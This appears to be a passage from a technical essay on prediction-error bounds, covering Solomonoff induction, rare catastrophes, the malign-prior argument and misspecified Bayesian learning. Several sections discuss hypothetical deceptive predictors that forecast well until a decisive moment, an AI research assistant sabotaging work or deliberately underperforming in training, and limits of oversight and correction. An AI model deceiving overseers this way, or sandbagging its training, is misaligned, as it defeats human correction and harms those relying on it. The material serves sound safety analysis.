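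The informed user then makes 4,500 errors on average and the mixture's user makes 5,500, an excess of 1,000. The total KL divergence is 50.1 nats, so the sharper form of the bound limits the excess to 1,001. Hutter proves that in classes like this one, every other deterministic predictor also has a case where its excess is at least half what the formula gives.

The coin example shows that the bound is tight as a function of D. It doesn't show whether the bound is tight as a function of the prior weight, because ln(1/w) is 6,931 nats, far above the actual D. Hutter's second example has only two hypotheses, whose forecasts approach one half from opposite sides. The true hypothesis has a very small prior weight, and the excess is of order √(L × ln(1/w))/ln n. The bound's dependence on the prior weight is therefore also close to the best possible.

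Both examples rely on true probabilities close to the decision threshold, where a small log-loss error can change the decision. If the true probability always stays at least some fixed distance from the threshold, the total excess is finite even when L is not. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.14 every day and the threshold for taking an umbrella is 0.125, as before. A forecast that leads the user to wear sunglasses must be below 0.125, which adds at least 0.001 nats of expected log loss. A total of 69.3 nats allows about 70,000 such days on average. Each adds 0.012 of excess decision loss, so the total stays below about 840 over all future days.

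### Losses with a large worst case

So far every loss has been between 0 and 1. Suppose instead that losses run from 0 to H. Dividing them all by H leaves the best responses and D unchanged and turns the informed user's loss into L/H. Applying the bound and multiplying the result by H gives

excess decision loss ≤ 2HD + 2√(HLD).

This is a simplified form of a theorem in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, which also allows the losses to change from round to round and depend on what has happened so far. In the table, w stays at 2^−100 and L at 1,000 while the worst possible loss grows.

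| Worst possible loss H | Bound on excess loss | Bound divided by H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 665 | 665 |
| 100 | 19,100 | 191 |
| 10,000 | 1.44 million | 144 |
| 1,000,000 | 139 million | 139 |

As H grows, the first term dominates and the bound approaches 139 worst-case losses. That may be acceptable for soaked clothes, but the bound is useless for any disaster people could not survive even once. It is also trivially true for the first 138 rounds, which cannot contain 139 losses of any size. If the losses have no upper limit, there is no bound.

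A better proof would not remove the dependence on H. In the class with every 100-bit opening, suppose each wrong guess incurs a loss of H. Then for some sequence the user loses 100H, while the informed user loses nothing. Even with L = 0, the bound falls below one worst-case loss only if D is below one half. The prior weight guarantees this only if the truth has a weight above 0.61, so the user would have to be fairly confident of the truth before seeing any data.

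The bound also doesn't restrict which rounds the errors occur in, so a hypothesis could predict well for years and err only when the stakes are highest.

### What the theorem assumes

Hutter assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses and so has positive weight, that losses are bounded, and that decisions do not affect the outcomes.

The first assumption can be relaxed slightly. If the truth is outside the class, but the total KL divergence from the truth to some hypothesis with weight w is at most c over the entire sequence, then D is at most ln(1/w) + c. This covers a model whose errors shrink quickly toward zero, but not one that is wrong by the same small amount every day, because its total divergence eventually exceeds any fixed c.

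Many statistical models have a continuous parameter, such as an unknown chance of rain, so no single value has positive weight. Hutter shows that for most such models, each parameter adds about half the logarithm of the number of rounds to D. One parameter adds roughly six nats over the first million rounds. The decision bound still holds, but D rises slowly instead of staying below a fixed limit.

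A less obvious difficulty is that the weight is assigned to a hypothesis about the whole sequence, including parts that no decision depends on. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be extremely complex. The usual bound depends on the complexity of the rule and the distribution together, so a simple rule does not guarantee a small D.

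Bauwens and Kuznetsov therefore ask what Solomonoff induction guarantees when only the labels follow a computable rule and the inputs are arbitrary. The total probability given to wrong labels then has no fixed limit, and for some sets of N inputs it grows almost as fast as the logarithm of N, even if the correct label is always 0. The sum of the squares of these probabilities is finite, however. Each misclassification adds at least a quarter to that sum, so the number of misclassifications is also finite. For rules that run within a fixed time limit, the bound on the sum is polynomial in the length of the rule's program. For computable rules in general, the proven bound is exponential in that length.

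### How far universality reaches

The first assumption seems almost harmless for Solomonoff induction, because its hypotheses include every computable process. Hutter calls the assumption very weak, arguing that all valid physical theories are computable to any desired precision. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, replies that it is still a substantive assumption about the world and is hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that nature, as far as he knows, does not face the same limits on computation as statisticians.

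Sterkenburg's main objection is that no computer can carry out the method. He adapts an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence of bits by calculating the predictor's forecast in each round and choosing a bit to which the forecast gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor then incurs at least one bit of log loss in every round. Solomonoff's mixture makes only finitely many errors on the same sequence, because it gives positive weight to every sequence that a program can generate. No computable predictor can therefore match the mixture's guarantee for all computable truths, so the mixture itself cannot be computable.

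Leonid Levin's version of the theory widens the class to include programs that may stop producing output. A computer can then approximate the mixture's probability for any sequence from below, with estimates that never decrease. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, so its estimates can rise or fall. They converge, but the user cannot tell how close the current one is. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who needs a forecast must stop the calculation at some point. If a program determines the stopping point, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

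Changing the universal computer also multiplies the prior weights by factors that do not depend on the data but can be enormous. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a sufficiently poor choice of computer makes the bound on log loss arbitrarily large. A truth with weight 2^−100 on one computer might have weight 2^−1,000,000 on another, which would raise the limit on errors from 100 to a million. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method approximates Solomonoff induction for some choice of computer and time limit. Advice to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore gives little guidance, and he concludes that every usable method must rely on restrictive assumptions about its data. A mixture over a smaller, computable class keeps all of Hutter's bounds, but only for truths inside that class.

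In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a trained predictor whose expected total log loss, on sequences drawn from the mixture, is within η bits of the mixture's own. They calculate that if the true hypothesis has weight w in the mixture, the predictor's total squared error can be as large as order log(1/w) + η/w. The second term is negligible when w is large but dominates when w is very small.

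The construction starts from an opening stretch of a sequence to which the mixture assigns a tiny probability q. The flawed predictor copies the mixture except after this opening, when it forecasts 50% for each of the next N bits. This adds at most qN bits to its expected log loss, because the opening occurs so rarely. If q is 2^−100 and the allowed increase η is a thousandth of a bit, N can exceed 10^27. When the truth is a fixed sequence with that opening, the predictor does no better than a coin flip for those N rounds, whereas the exact mixture makes at most 100 errors if the sequence has weight 2^−100.

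The damage is slight on average: Li and Teng prove that if the truth is drawn at random according to the prior weights, the approximation adds at most 0.69η to the expected squared error. A predictor can therefore do very well on a broad set of tests and still fail badly on a truth with low weight. Li and Teng suggest giving important but rare kinds of task a larger share of the training data. If a family of tasks makes up a share λ of the training mixture, the extra error averaged over that family is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before. With a share of 1% and the same η, the second term falls to a tenth of a bit. Someone must identify the important tasks before training, however, and a low average error over a family can still include a failure on one of its members.

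## Rare disasters and the timing of errors

In a realizable problem, a Bayesian mixture's total excess log loss never exceeds ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight on the true model. Decision losses can still be high when some possible losses are very large, because errors about a rare event add almost nothing to the log loss total until the event has happened several times, and because the bound doesn't restrict when errors occur. Hutter's bounds on decision loss cover both cases, but only by scaling with the worst possible loss.

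### Events too rare to register

Suppose that in each round a disaster has probability 10^−6 and causes a loss of 10^7 unless the user has taken a precaution. The precaution itself carries a loss of 1 and, like a flood wall, prevents the damage but not the event. It is worth taking whenever the forecast probability is above 10^−7. The true probability is ten times that, so a user who knows it takes the precaution and loses 1 in every round, while a user who doesn't take it has an expected loss of 10 per round.

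A forecast of 10^−8 is a hundred times too low. The user then skips the precaution and has an excess decision loss of 9 per round. The excess log loss is only

10^−6 × ln 100 − (10^−6 − 10^−8) ≈ 3.6 × 10^−6 nats.

The forecast of 0.5 for an event with probability 0.6 had an excess log loss more than 5,000 times as large. But if the losses from the two mistakes add up to 1, that forecast could raise a user's expected loss by at most 0.10.

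The error adds little log loss even though log loss gives so much weight to extreme thresholds, about ten million at 10^−7. The error affects only thresholds between 10^−8 and 10^−6, a range about a millionth wide. If the losses from the two mistakes are scaled to sum to 1, each user in that range loses at most a millionth. The large weight cancels only one of these two small factors. In general, underestimating a small probability p by a factor of r adds about p(ln r − 1 + 1/r) nats, which shrinks in proportion to p.

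The decision loss need not shrink with the log loss. In the table, the disaster's damage grows at the same rate as its probability falls, and the forecast probability is always a hundred times too low.

| True probability | Cost of disaster | Excess decision loss per round | Excess log loss per round (nats) | Rounds until the excess log loss reaches 69.3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 10^3 | 9 | 0.036 | 1,900 |
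| 10^−4 | 10^5 | 9 | 0.00036 | 192,000 |
| 10^−6 | 10^7 | 9 | 0.0000036 | 19.2 million |
| 10^−8 | 10^9 | 9 | 0.000000036 | 1.92 billion |

If the truth has prior weight 2^−100, the total cannot exceed 69.3 nats. In every row, the expected number of disasters before the total reaches that limit is about 19.

A Bayesian mixture of two hypotheses shows where this number comes from. One hypothesis gives the disaster its true probability of 10^−6, and the other gives it 10^−8. Each round without a disaster slightly raises the odds of the lower figure, and about 700,000 such rounds double them. A disaster multiplies the odds of the true hypothesis by 100. The mixture recommends the precaution as long as the true hypothesis has more than one eleventh of the weight. If the two start with equal weights, the mixture recommends the precaution at first, but there is a 10% chance that the first 2.3 million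 rounds pass without a disaster, which is long enough for it to drop the precaution. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^−100, the user typically suffers about 19 disasters before the mixture recommends the precaution.

Testing the forecasts in advance does not help much. A test of a million rounds has a 37% chance of containing no disaster. In that case, the forecaster who says 10^−8 has a total log loss of 0.01 nats and the one who says 10^−6 has 1 nat, so the worse forecaster scores better. If one disaster occurs, the better forecaster's total is lower by 3.6 nats, an average difference of only 0.0000036 nats per round.

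The inequalities for a single decision are also too loose to give much reassurance. With losses on this scale, the square-root bound allows an excess decision loss of about 13,400 per round when the actual excess is 9. It falls below 1 only if the excess log loss is below 2 × 10^−14 nats. The sharper inequality that Foster and Krishnamurthy use gives a bound of 27, but using it requires already knowing that the true and forecast probabilities are both around one in a million or less.

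Guarantees that average regret goes to zero have the same weakness, as Plaut and colleagues point out. Suppose total regret over 10,000 rounds is 100, the square root of the number of rounds. Average regret is then 0.01 per round. If this means a 0.01 chance of catastrophe in each round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 10,000 rounds is about 2 × 10^−44.

They therefore require the total chance of catastrophe, beyond that of a human mentor, to go to zero. They prove that, in general, no algorithm can achieve this while asking the mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. In the worst case, such an algorithm is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. Their positive result assumes, among other things, that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations.

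### One bit at the decisive moment

Total log loss can hide even an event that is not rare. Suppose the true hypothesis predicts every outcome with certainty. A rival hypothesis with the same prior weight makes the same predictions except at one moment, when it predicts the opposite, so no earlier observation can distinguish the two. If the data have eliminated every other hypothesis by then, the mixture gives each outcome a probability of 50%. It incurs one bit of log loss, the outcome eliminates the rival, and every later forecast is perfect.

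A single 50% forecast incurs one bit of log loss whether the user is deciding about an umbrella or an evacuation. If only one of the two possible mistakes is serious, the user can still avoid it by taking the precaution. But a doctor might have to choose between treatments for two diseases, each fatal to a patient who has the other disease. A 50% forecast then gives the doctor no reason to prefer either treatment, and under any fixed rule for choosing, the patient dies in one of the two cases.

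A rival with more weight than the truth can defeat a cautious user as well.

| Rival's weight relative to the truth | Forecast probability of what then happens | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% | 20 |

In the second row, someone who takes precautions against any danger with a forecast probability of at least 1% would take none. If the truth has a prior weight of 2^−100, the bound allows an error far more confident than any of these.

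Several rivals can also share the total. Suppose there are 1,023 rivals, each starting with the same weight as the truth and each wrong at a different moment. The mixture's total excess log loss is 10 bits, because the truth's share of the weight rises from 1/1,024 to 1. The mixture gives the wrong outcome a probability of 1/1,024 at the first of these moments and 1/2 at the last. Half of the 10 bits fall in the last 31 moments, so the worst forecasts come after a long record of nearly perfect ones.

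Such rivals are harder to find in Solomonoff induction than this suggests. The obvious way to write one is to take the program for the truth and add an exception, which takes extra bits to describe. Picking out an arbitrary moment among the first million takes about 20 bits, which cuts the rival's weight to about a millionth of the truth's. At that moment, the mixture then gives the wrong outcome a probability of about one in a million. A rival is dangerous only if it can err at an important moment without needing extra bits to specify that moment. The malign-prior argument, discussed below, is about such rivals.

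### Regret not yet used up

For a Bayesian mixture, the remaining allowance has an exact formula. Let v be the truth's weight after the data seen so far. By Bayes' rule, the mixture's excess log loss on those data is ln(v/w), and its expected excess on all future data is at most ln(1/v). The two add up to ln(1/w). A long stretch without excess loss therefore leaves the remaining allowance as large as it was. Just before the decisive moment in the two-hypothesis example, v is one half and one bit remains. Nobody can calculate v without knowing which hypothesis is true.

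Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, and Christiano discussed the same difficulty for regret bounds in an online exchange. They were discussing Christiano's proposal to train an AI system on answers assembled from many calls to its current version, each on an easier subtask. Dai suggested that a regret bound could protect against changes in the inputs after deployment. If the bound grows like √T over T rounds and regret has already reached it during training, later rounds can add only about 1/√T regret each on average, whatever the inputs are. After a million rounds, that would be about one mistake per thousand rounds.

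Christiano replied that using up the regret in training was extremely infeasible. Developers would have to know the exact bound, which they don't, and find every mistake the model could make. He wanted to use only the bound on total regret. Dai then gave the example that if the regret so far is 1,000 below that bound, the next 1,000 answers could all be wrong.

Christiano accepted this and proposed to ask 1,001 times, which he expected to be a tiny fraction of the training. He had in mind a search for inputs on which another model would behave dangerously. Even if the searcher fails in 10% of its searches, the model under test need not fail on 10% of its inputs. Repeating the search could therefore turn a guarantee about averages into one about the worst case. Dai objected that the searcher could do well on average and still fail on the one model that developers were about to use. Christiano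 suggested devoting about half of the training tasks to testing the current model, so that failing on it would ruin the average. Developers could also freeze a model that seemed safe and keep testing it for much longer.

Dai still worried that the parts of the system that learn from people might make many of the errors their regret bounds allow only after deployment, when the system would be working much faster than people could correct it. Christiano agreed that this could happen, and said the same was true of any machine-learning system. He thought that if his general approach worked at all, it was more likely than not that developers could reduce people's role to answering small, simple queries, or eliminate it.

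Repetition works well when a wrong answer is only a failed test, but not when it is an irreversible action, because the other 1,000 attempts come too late. Christiano had made much the same point earlier in the exchange, writing that a deployed system can perform arbitrarily badly until someone supplies corrective data, and that supplying it is generally impossible after a catastrophic failure.

### The low-stakes condition

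Christiano (2021), in *low stakes alignment*, made this limitation part of the definition of a problem. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. Developers keep retraining the system on the cases that actually arise. The goal is a total utility within

O(ρk√T)

of what an aligned system would achieve, meaning one that acts as its developers intend. The symbols have these meanings:

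- T is the number of decisions.
- ρ is an upper limit on how much the choice of output in any one round can change expected utility, assuming that the system behaves as intended in every later round.
- k is the delay before training takes effect. Developers can train on all data up to round t before the system decides in round t + k.
- O(…) means "at most some constant times".

The argument for the goal starts with a history in which every decision is aligned and replaces the decisions one at a time, from first to last, with those the system actually makes. Each replacement changes the expected utility by the difference in value between the system's output and the aligned output in that round, assuming aligned behaviour afterwards. The sum of these differences is the total shortfall. If the training objective measures them correctly, a bound on the learner's regret is also a bound on the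 shortfall.

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, has regret of order √T if the loss is convex and regret is measured against a fixed model. Christiano works through the case k = 1 and expects longer delays to behave similarly. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so there is no proof for neural networks. He argues that failures of optimisation hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, and that the experiments he knows of fit the theory.

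The table shows how quickly the bound stops guaranteeing anything. In it, the system makes a million decisions, the total value at stake is also a million, and the hidden constant is 1.

| ρ | k | ρk√T | Share of the value at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 times |

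In the third row, retraining is too slow. No decision can lose more than ρ, so the total shortfall is at most ρT, and the bound is no tighter than this once k reaches √T. In the fourth row, a single decision can destroy only one part in 100,000 of the value, but this is still too much for a system that retrains after every 100 decisions. In the last row, one decision can destroy all of the value, and even immediate retraining does not help.

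More rounds shrink the bound as a share of total value if each decision adds value of its own. With ρ = 1, k = 1,000 and each decision worth 1, the bound falls from 100% of the total at a million decisions to 10% at a hundred million. But if a mistake can forfeit all later value, more rounds make the bound worse. The largest possible loss ρ is then about T, so the bound grows like T√T, faster than the total value.

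The rare disaster from the start of this section counts as low-stakes under this definition because ρ measures expected utility, so skipping the precaution makes a difference of only 9. With k = 1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 9,000, compared with a shortfall of 9 million from never taking the precaution. But this requires an objective that penalizes the system by 9 each time it skips the precaution. An objective that counts only actual damage would give no penalty in almost every round, and then a penalty of 10^7 in a single round. Christiano's condition thus removes the problem of changing inputs but, as he intended, still requires finding a good objective. He grants that nobody can calculate the true utilities and would settle for doing as well as the aligned system in subjective expectation.

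He also does not treat low-stakes situations as safe by definition. Even if safeguards slowed down every large change, things could still get worse through thousands of small steps that people do not understand.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build this condition into an outline argument that an AI research assistant inside an AI company would not sabotage its work. The assistant learns through debates between AI systems, with rewards that depend on a human judge. Their case has four claims:

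1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debates.
2. A system that plays in this way makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a chosen level.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

Much of the design serves to keep ρ and k small. One copy of the system only answers questions and cannot run code. Another does research in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre. If a single false result could do unacceptable harm, the fourth claim would fail at any error rate above zero, and continued training would correct the error only after the harm was done. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind. They also need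 evidence that the system is not deliberately avoiding good strategies in training, because otherwise its training record would be a poor guide to its error rate.

### The malign-prior argument

The rivals described so far came with their exceptions written in. Christiano's argument about the universal distribution, which *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* traces to a 2016 blog post, is that some short programs would err at important moments without any such exception. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets it out at length. It has these steps:

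1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws.
2. In some of those universes, agents with preferences evolve and gain control of much of their surroundings.
3. Some of these agents realise that people in other universes may use the universal distribution to make decisions, and want to influence those decisions.
4. They can control some simply described part of their universe, and the programs that output that part count as hypotheses in the distribution.
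5. By simulating the people who use the distribution, they can make that output match the data those people see, so their hypothesis predicts well and gains weight.
6. At an important decision, they change the output to suit their own aims.
7. Therefore, the forecasts behind important decisions may be partly under the control of such agents.

This is consistent with the bound on log loss. If the manipulators' hypotheses together had 1,000 times the truth's weight when they changed their output, exposing them would add about 10 bits to the mixture's log loss.

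For the first two steps, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Programmers have written it in between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Adding a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life and a rule for reading out one cell brings his estimate to about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. He guesses that it takes at least a million bytes to describe the observations of someone who is using the universal distribution to make an important decision, so the bytes needed to describe a universe with agents in it are negligible by comparison.

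The agents' hypothesis has to be compared with the straightforward one, which must describe our universe and then pick out the stream of data that someone is trying to predict. Xu argues that the agents have an advantage because they can ignore every universe they don't want to influence and concentrate on people whose version of the distribution gives the agents a high weight. If between one in a million and one in a billion universes contain people who use such a version, and one decision in a thousand is important, this focus gives the agents an advantage of a billion to a trillion times, or 30 to 40 bits.

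Xu accepts that exceptions can make a program longer, but answers that the agents' plan is not part of the program, which contains only the laws and the starting pattern. The agents work out for themselves that they should predict well first and interfere later, so the program need not describe the decisive moment. This seems right, and it means that one cannot simply appeal to the shortness of honest programs, but it does not show that the manipulators' program is shorter.

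Other objections concern what the agents could do. They cannot observe which part of their universe a program outputs. Xu suggests that they would guess the simplest possibilities and use several at once. In the Game of Life, the simplest rule reads a cell from the beginning, long before any agents exist. Xu, following Christiano, replies that the honest hypothesis must also specify where its data begin, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions. Simulating other universes would take enormous computing power, which would matter to the agents even though it does not affect a program's weight in the universal distribution. They might still find it worthwhile if one investment gave them influence over many universes. If different groups of agents wanted different things, their efforts might cancel out, but a single simple universe could dominate any given decision.

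These replies show only that the strategy is possible. The byte counts and the factors of a million are guesses, and the result depends on a small difference between two description lengths that nobody has calculated. Xu says the claim is closer to an existence claim, since one sufficiently simple universe with interested agents would be enough.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth explains why he came to take the argument more seriously. People who make predictions about our universe live in it, so they expect their data to come from a sensor on an inhabited planet. Solomonoff induction's prior doesn't include this assumption, so the data might as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The honest hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a predictor on a planet with life. A hypothesis about manipulators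 already implies most of this information, because the manipulators are interested only in decision makers.

Wyeth calls the universe making the predictions Predictoria and the universe trying to influence it Adversaria. He quotes an example by Dai in which both have the same laws of physics, so each hypothesis consists of those laws, a starting condition and a pointer to the place where the data appear. Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each with roughly the weight of the original, so together they outweigh it. The number of simulations matters only if pointing to one of them takes no more bits than pointing to the original, but naming one item out of a trillion takes about 40 bits.

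Wyeth adds that the hypothesis must also specify when the interference happens. Few moments have short descriptions. For example, fewer than 1,100 can be described in nine bits or fewer. Important moments that are simple to describe must therefore become rarer over time, and Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody is interfering. He doesn't consider this a complete answer, because the process could take many years and the risk would be greatest around important decisions.

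He also lists the argument's requirements. Adversaria has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have vast computing power, and contain agents who care a great deal about influencing other universes. These agents may also have to coordinate with similar agents elsewhere. Predictoria has to be computable, preferably simple, and able to reason about Adversaria. Even if all of this holds, Wyeth thinks that Adversaria has no large advantage at the start and loses weight over time. He guesses that the universal distribution probably isn't malign in practice. He is unsure whether the question matters for real systems, which would have to use some approximation that the argument might not apply to.

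### A bound for changing inputs

Neural networks do not run every possible program, so a bound on their errors needs a different measure of simplicity. Bushnaq takes a learner that starts with a uniform prior over the settings of a network's parameters and updates it by Bayes' rule. The task is to predict yes-or-no labels for a series of inputs, which may come from anywhere and change at any time. Choose any one setting as a reference, and a tolerance ε. Over n labels, measured in bits,

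learner's expected log loss ≤ reference's expected log loss + nε + C.

C is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the volume of all parameter settings to the volume of those whose log-probabilities are within ε of the reference's on every input. It is the number of bits needed to specify the reference to that precision, and it replaces ln(1/w). A smaller ε reduces the middle term but increases C.

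Suppose the reference predicts every label perfectly, and a fraction 2^−1,000,000 of the volume matches it to within 0.001 bits per label. Over a billion labels, the learner's total log loss is at most two million bits, an average of 0.002 bits per label. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit of loss, so the learner guesses wrong at most two million times.

The bound allows the inputs to change, so it still holds if a classifier trained on outdoor photographs of animals starts to receive indoor ones. But it would also hold if all two million mistakes it permits came in the first week after the change. If the classifier made only some of those mistakes while training on outdoor photographs, the bound still permits the rest on indoor ones.

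C can be large because the parameter settings must match the reference on every input. The settings that match it on all outdoor photographs include those that match it everywhere, and may fill a far greater volume. If they fill 1,000 times the volume, and the extra ones all misjudge the first indoor photograph, the learner will get that photograph wrong, with a log loss of about 10 bits. The extra settings correspond to the heavier rival in the earlier table. Bushnaq notes that leaving out inputs that will certainly never arise, such as images above a certain brightness, can tighten the bound. The result also assumes exact Bayesian updating, which ordinary training does not do.

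In the comments on Wyeth's essay, Bushnaq doubted that anyone could make the malign-prior argument precise without running into one of Wyeth's obstacles. He proposed to avoid the infinite version of Solomonoff induction by using only programs of limited length and running time, and he relied on a related bound for this learner. Its total log loss exceeds that of any program in the set by at most about that program's length in bits.

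Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, objected that a limit on running time would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computation. The learner would instead find some efficient program that worked, with no guarantee that it described reality. That program might be a learner with its own goals, since such a learner can easily be shorter to describe than a moderately complex world. Bushnaq didn't share this intuition. He thought the shortest way to write a program would almost never be a general learner that runs it.

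When asked how he knew that the winning program would have no goals of its own, Bushnaq cited the bounds on prediction error. Gillen answered that a program with goals could predict well until a false prediction served those goals. It could also make false predictions about actions that nobody was likely to take. He said he might pay $400 for a post explaining why the bounds rule this out. Bushnaq replied that the bound covers the total expected error over all the data, but would not hold for real programs that could interfere with their hardware. Gillen said that he knew the bound, and that the programs he feared would keep their total error well below it.

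Gillen is right about timing, as the one-moment example shows. A rival program with the same weight as the truth can cause an even-odds forecast at the decisive moment, while the total log loss stays one bit above the truth's. Bushnaq's bound does limit how often this can happen. A program that makes a confident false prediction loses almost all its weight when the outcome appears, so each such program can distort the forecast roughly once, and the total number of bits limits how many of these errors can occur. That limit is valuable if the user can survive each error. To rule out even one, the user needs a reason to think that such programs have much less weight than the truth, or a rule for deferring to a human when hypotheses with substantial weight disagree.

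## When no model in the class is right

Hutter's bounds assume that one of the hypotheses is true. When none is, learning by log loss favours the hypothesis with the lowest log loss. That hypothesis can lead to worse decisions than another in the class, as the umbrella example with two wrong hypotheses showed.

### A lower log loss and a worse decision

Suppose a clinic sees two equally common groups of patients. An unnecessary treatment has a loss of 0.1 and a missed case has a loss of 0.9, so the clinic should treat anyone whose chance of disease is above 10%. It has two models to choose from.

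| | Low-risk group | High-risk group | Average excess log loss (nats) | Average excess decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 8% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 11% | 60% | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 8% | 40% | 0.041 | 0 |

Model A has about a sixteenth of model B's excess log loss, but it leads the clinic to treat the whole low-risk group unnecessarily. Model B's much larger error does no harm, because treatment is the right choice at both 40% and 60% risk.

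This conflict cannot arise in a realizable problem, where the true model is in the class and is best under both log loss and the decision loss. When each model is wrong about one group, log loss applies a single tradeoff between the two errors to users at all thresholds. A clinic with a threshold of 50% would be right to prefer model A, since model B would leave the high-risk group untreated.

More data can make the decisions worse. A Bayesian mixture that starts with equal weights forecasts 9.5% for the low-risk group, so the clinic correctly leaves those patients untreated. Each new patient adds an average of 0.038 nats to the log odds of model A. After about 18 patients, model A's weight reaches two-thirds, the forecast passes 10%, and the clinic starts treating everyone. The square-root bound still limits the average excess decision loss to 0.035, but this limit stops shrinking because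 more data can't remove model A's error.

### Bayesian learning that never settles on the best classifier

Grünwald and Langford construct a different failure in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*. In their problem, the single model with the lowest expected log loss is also the best classifier, but Bayesian learning never converges to it.

Each example has a yes-or-no label and infinitely many yes-or-no features, and each classifier uses one feature as its guess. In one version of the problem, one good classifier is wrong on 20% of examples, and the rest, the bad classifiers, are wrong on 30%. Every bad classifier is right on the easy 40% of examples, and its guess on each of the hard 60% is an independent coin flip.

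Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so Grünwald and Langford turn each classifier into a probability model in the standard way, by assuming that it errs at the same rate on every input. None of the resulting models is true. On an easy example, the agreement among the features reveals the label, but each model still assigns its usual probability of error.

After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, any particular bad classifier has been right every time with probability 2^−600. But the list is infinite, so one of roughly the first 2^600 classifiers has probably been right every time by chance. The prior falls slowly, giving the classifier in position k a weight of about 1/k, so this classifier has a prior penalty of about 600 bits and almost no log loss on the data. The good classifier has a small prior penalty but a log loss of about 722 bits. The bad classifier therefore has roughly 2^120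 times as much weight, and it will be wrong on 30% of new examples. More data will reveal its errors, but by then another classifier further down the list will have been right on every example.

The same argument works whenever the bad classifiers' error rate is below half the entropy, in bits, of the good classifier's error rate. The gap is widest when the good classifier is wrong 20% of the time, and Bayesian learning can then be wrong nearly 36% of the time. Grünwald and Langford make the bad classifiers wrong on slightly more than half of the hard examples, so that a full Bayesian forecast doesn't benefit from averaging over many lucky classifiers.

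Log loss does not reveal the problem. The mixture's total log loss is at most about 600 bits, against 722 for the good classifier, so its log-loss regret is negative even though it makes about 50% more mistakes. It does well on log loss because it can assign the correct label a probability near 1 on the easy examples, while losing about one bit on each hard one. The log-loss guarantee still limits the number of mistakes, since each one adds at least one bit. If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, the mixture's long-run average error rate is at most about 8%.

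The result depends on several assumptions:

- The set of classifiers is rich enough that some member fits any sample by luck. With a finite set, or one that is simple in a suitable sense, Bayesian learning does find the best classifier.
- The prior falls slowly down the list. If it falls like 1/k² instead, the bad classifiers' error rate must be below a quarter of the entropy instead of half, so the possible gap is smaller.
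- The prior on error rates is positive everywhere. The prior weight of the good classifier can be anything below 1.

Grünwald and Langford concede that statisticians mostly use this conversion for classifiers with real-valued outputs, whereas theirs output only yes or no. Decision trees usually have a separate error rate for each leaf, which avoids the misspecification but makes the set of models much larger.

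### Repairs to Bayesian learning

If the class included every mixture of its models, the posterior would converge to the mixture with the lowest KL divergence from the true distribution. But Grünwald and Langford point out that this mixture may classify worse than the best original classifier.

They prove that a simpler method does find the best classifier. It minimises an upper bound on the error rate itself:

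error rate on the sample + √((ln(1/prior weight) + ln m)/(2m)),

where m is the number of examples. After 1,000 examples, the lucky classifier scores about 0 + 0.46. A good classifier with prior weight one half scores about 0.20 + 0.06, so the method chooses it.

The failure also occurs in less contrived settings. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) finds it in ordinary linear regression when the model assumes constant noise but the noise varies. The posterior moves to more and more complicated models as data accumulate. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), learning eventually succeeds when there are finitely many submodels, but it may still choose arbitrarily bad ones at fairly large sample sizes.

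The 2014 paper's remedy, SafeBayes, raises the likelihood to a power called the learning rate, which it estimates from the data. A power below one makes each observation count for less. In the example above, a power of one half would reduce the good classifier's 722 bits to 361 but leave the lucky classifier's handicap at 600, so the good classifier would outweigh the lucky one.

Frazier and Knoblauch (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, instead look for the weighted average of models that predicts best, and under misspecification their posterior does not concentrate on one model. But better prediction alone would not help the clinic, because the weighted average of its two models that minimizes log loss gives model A about 95% of the weight and forecasts 10.8% for the low-risk group, which is still above the threshold.

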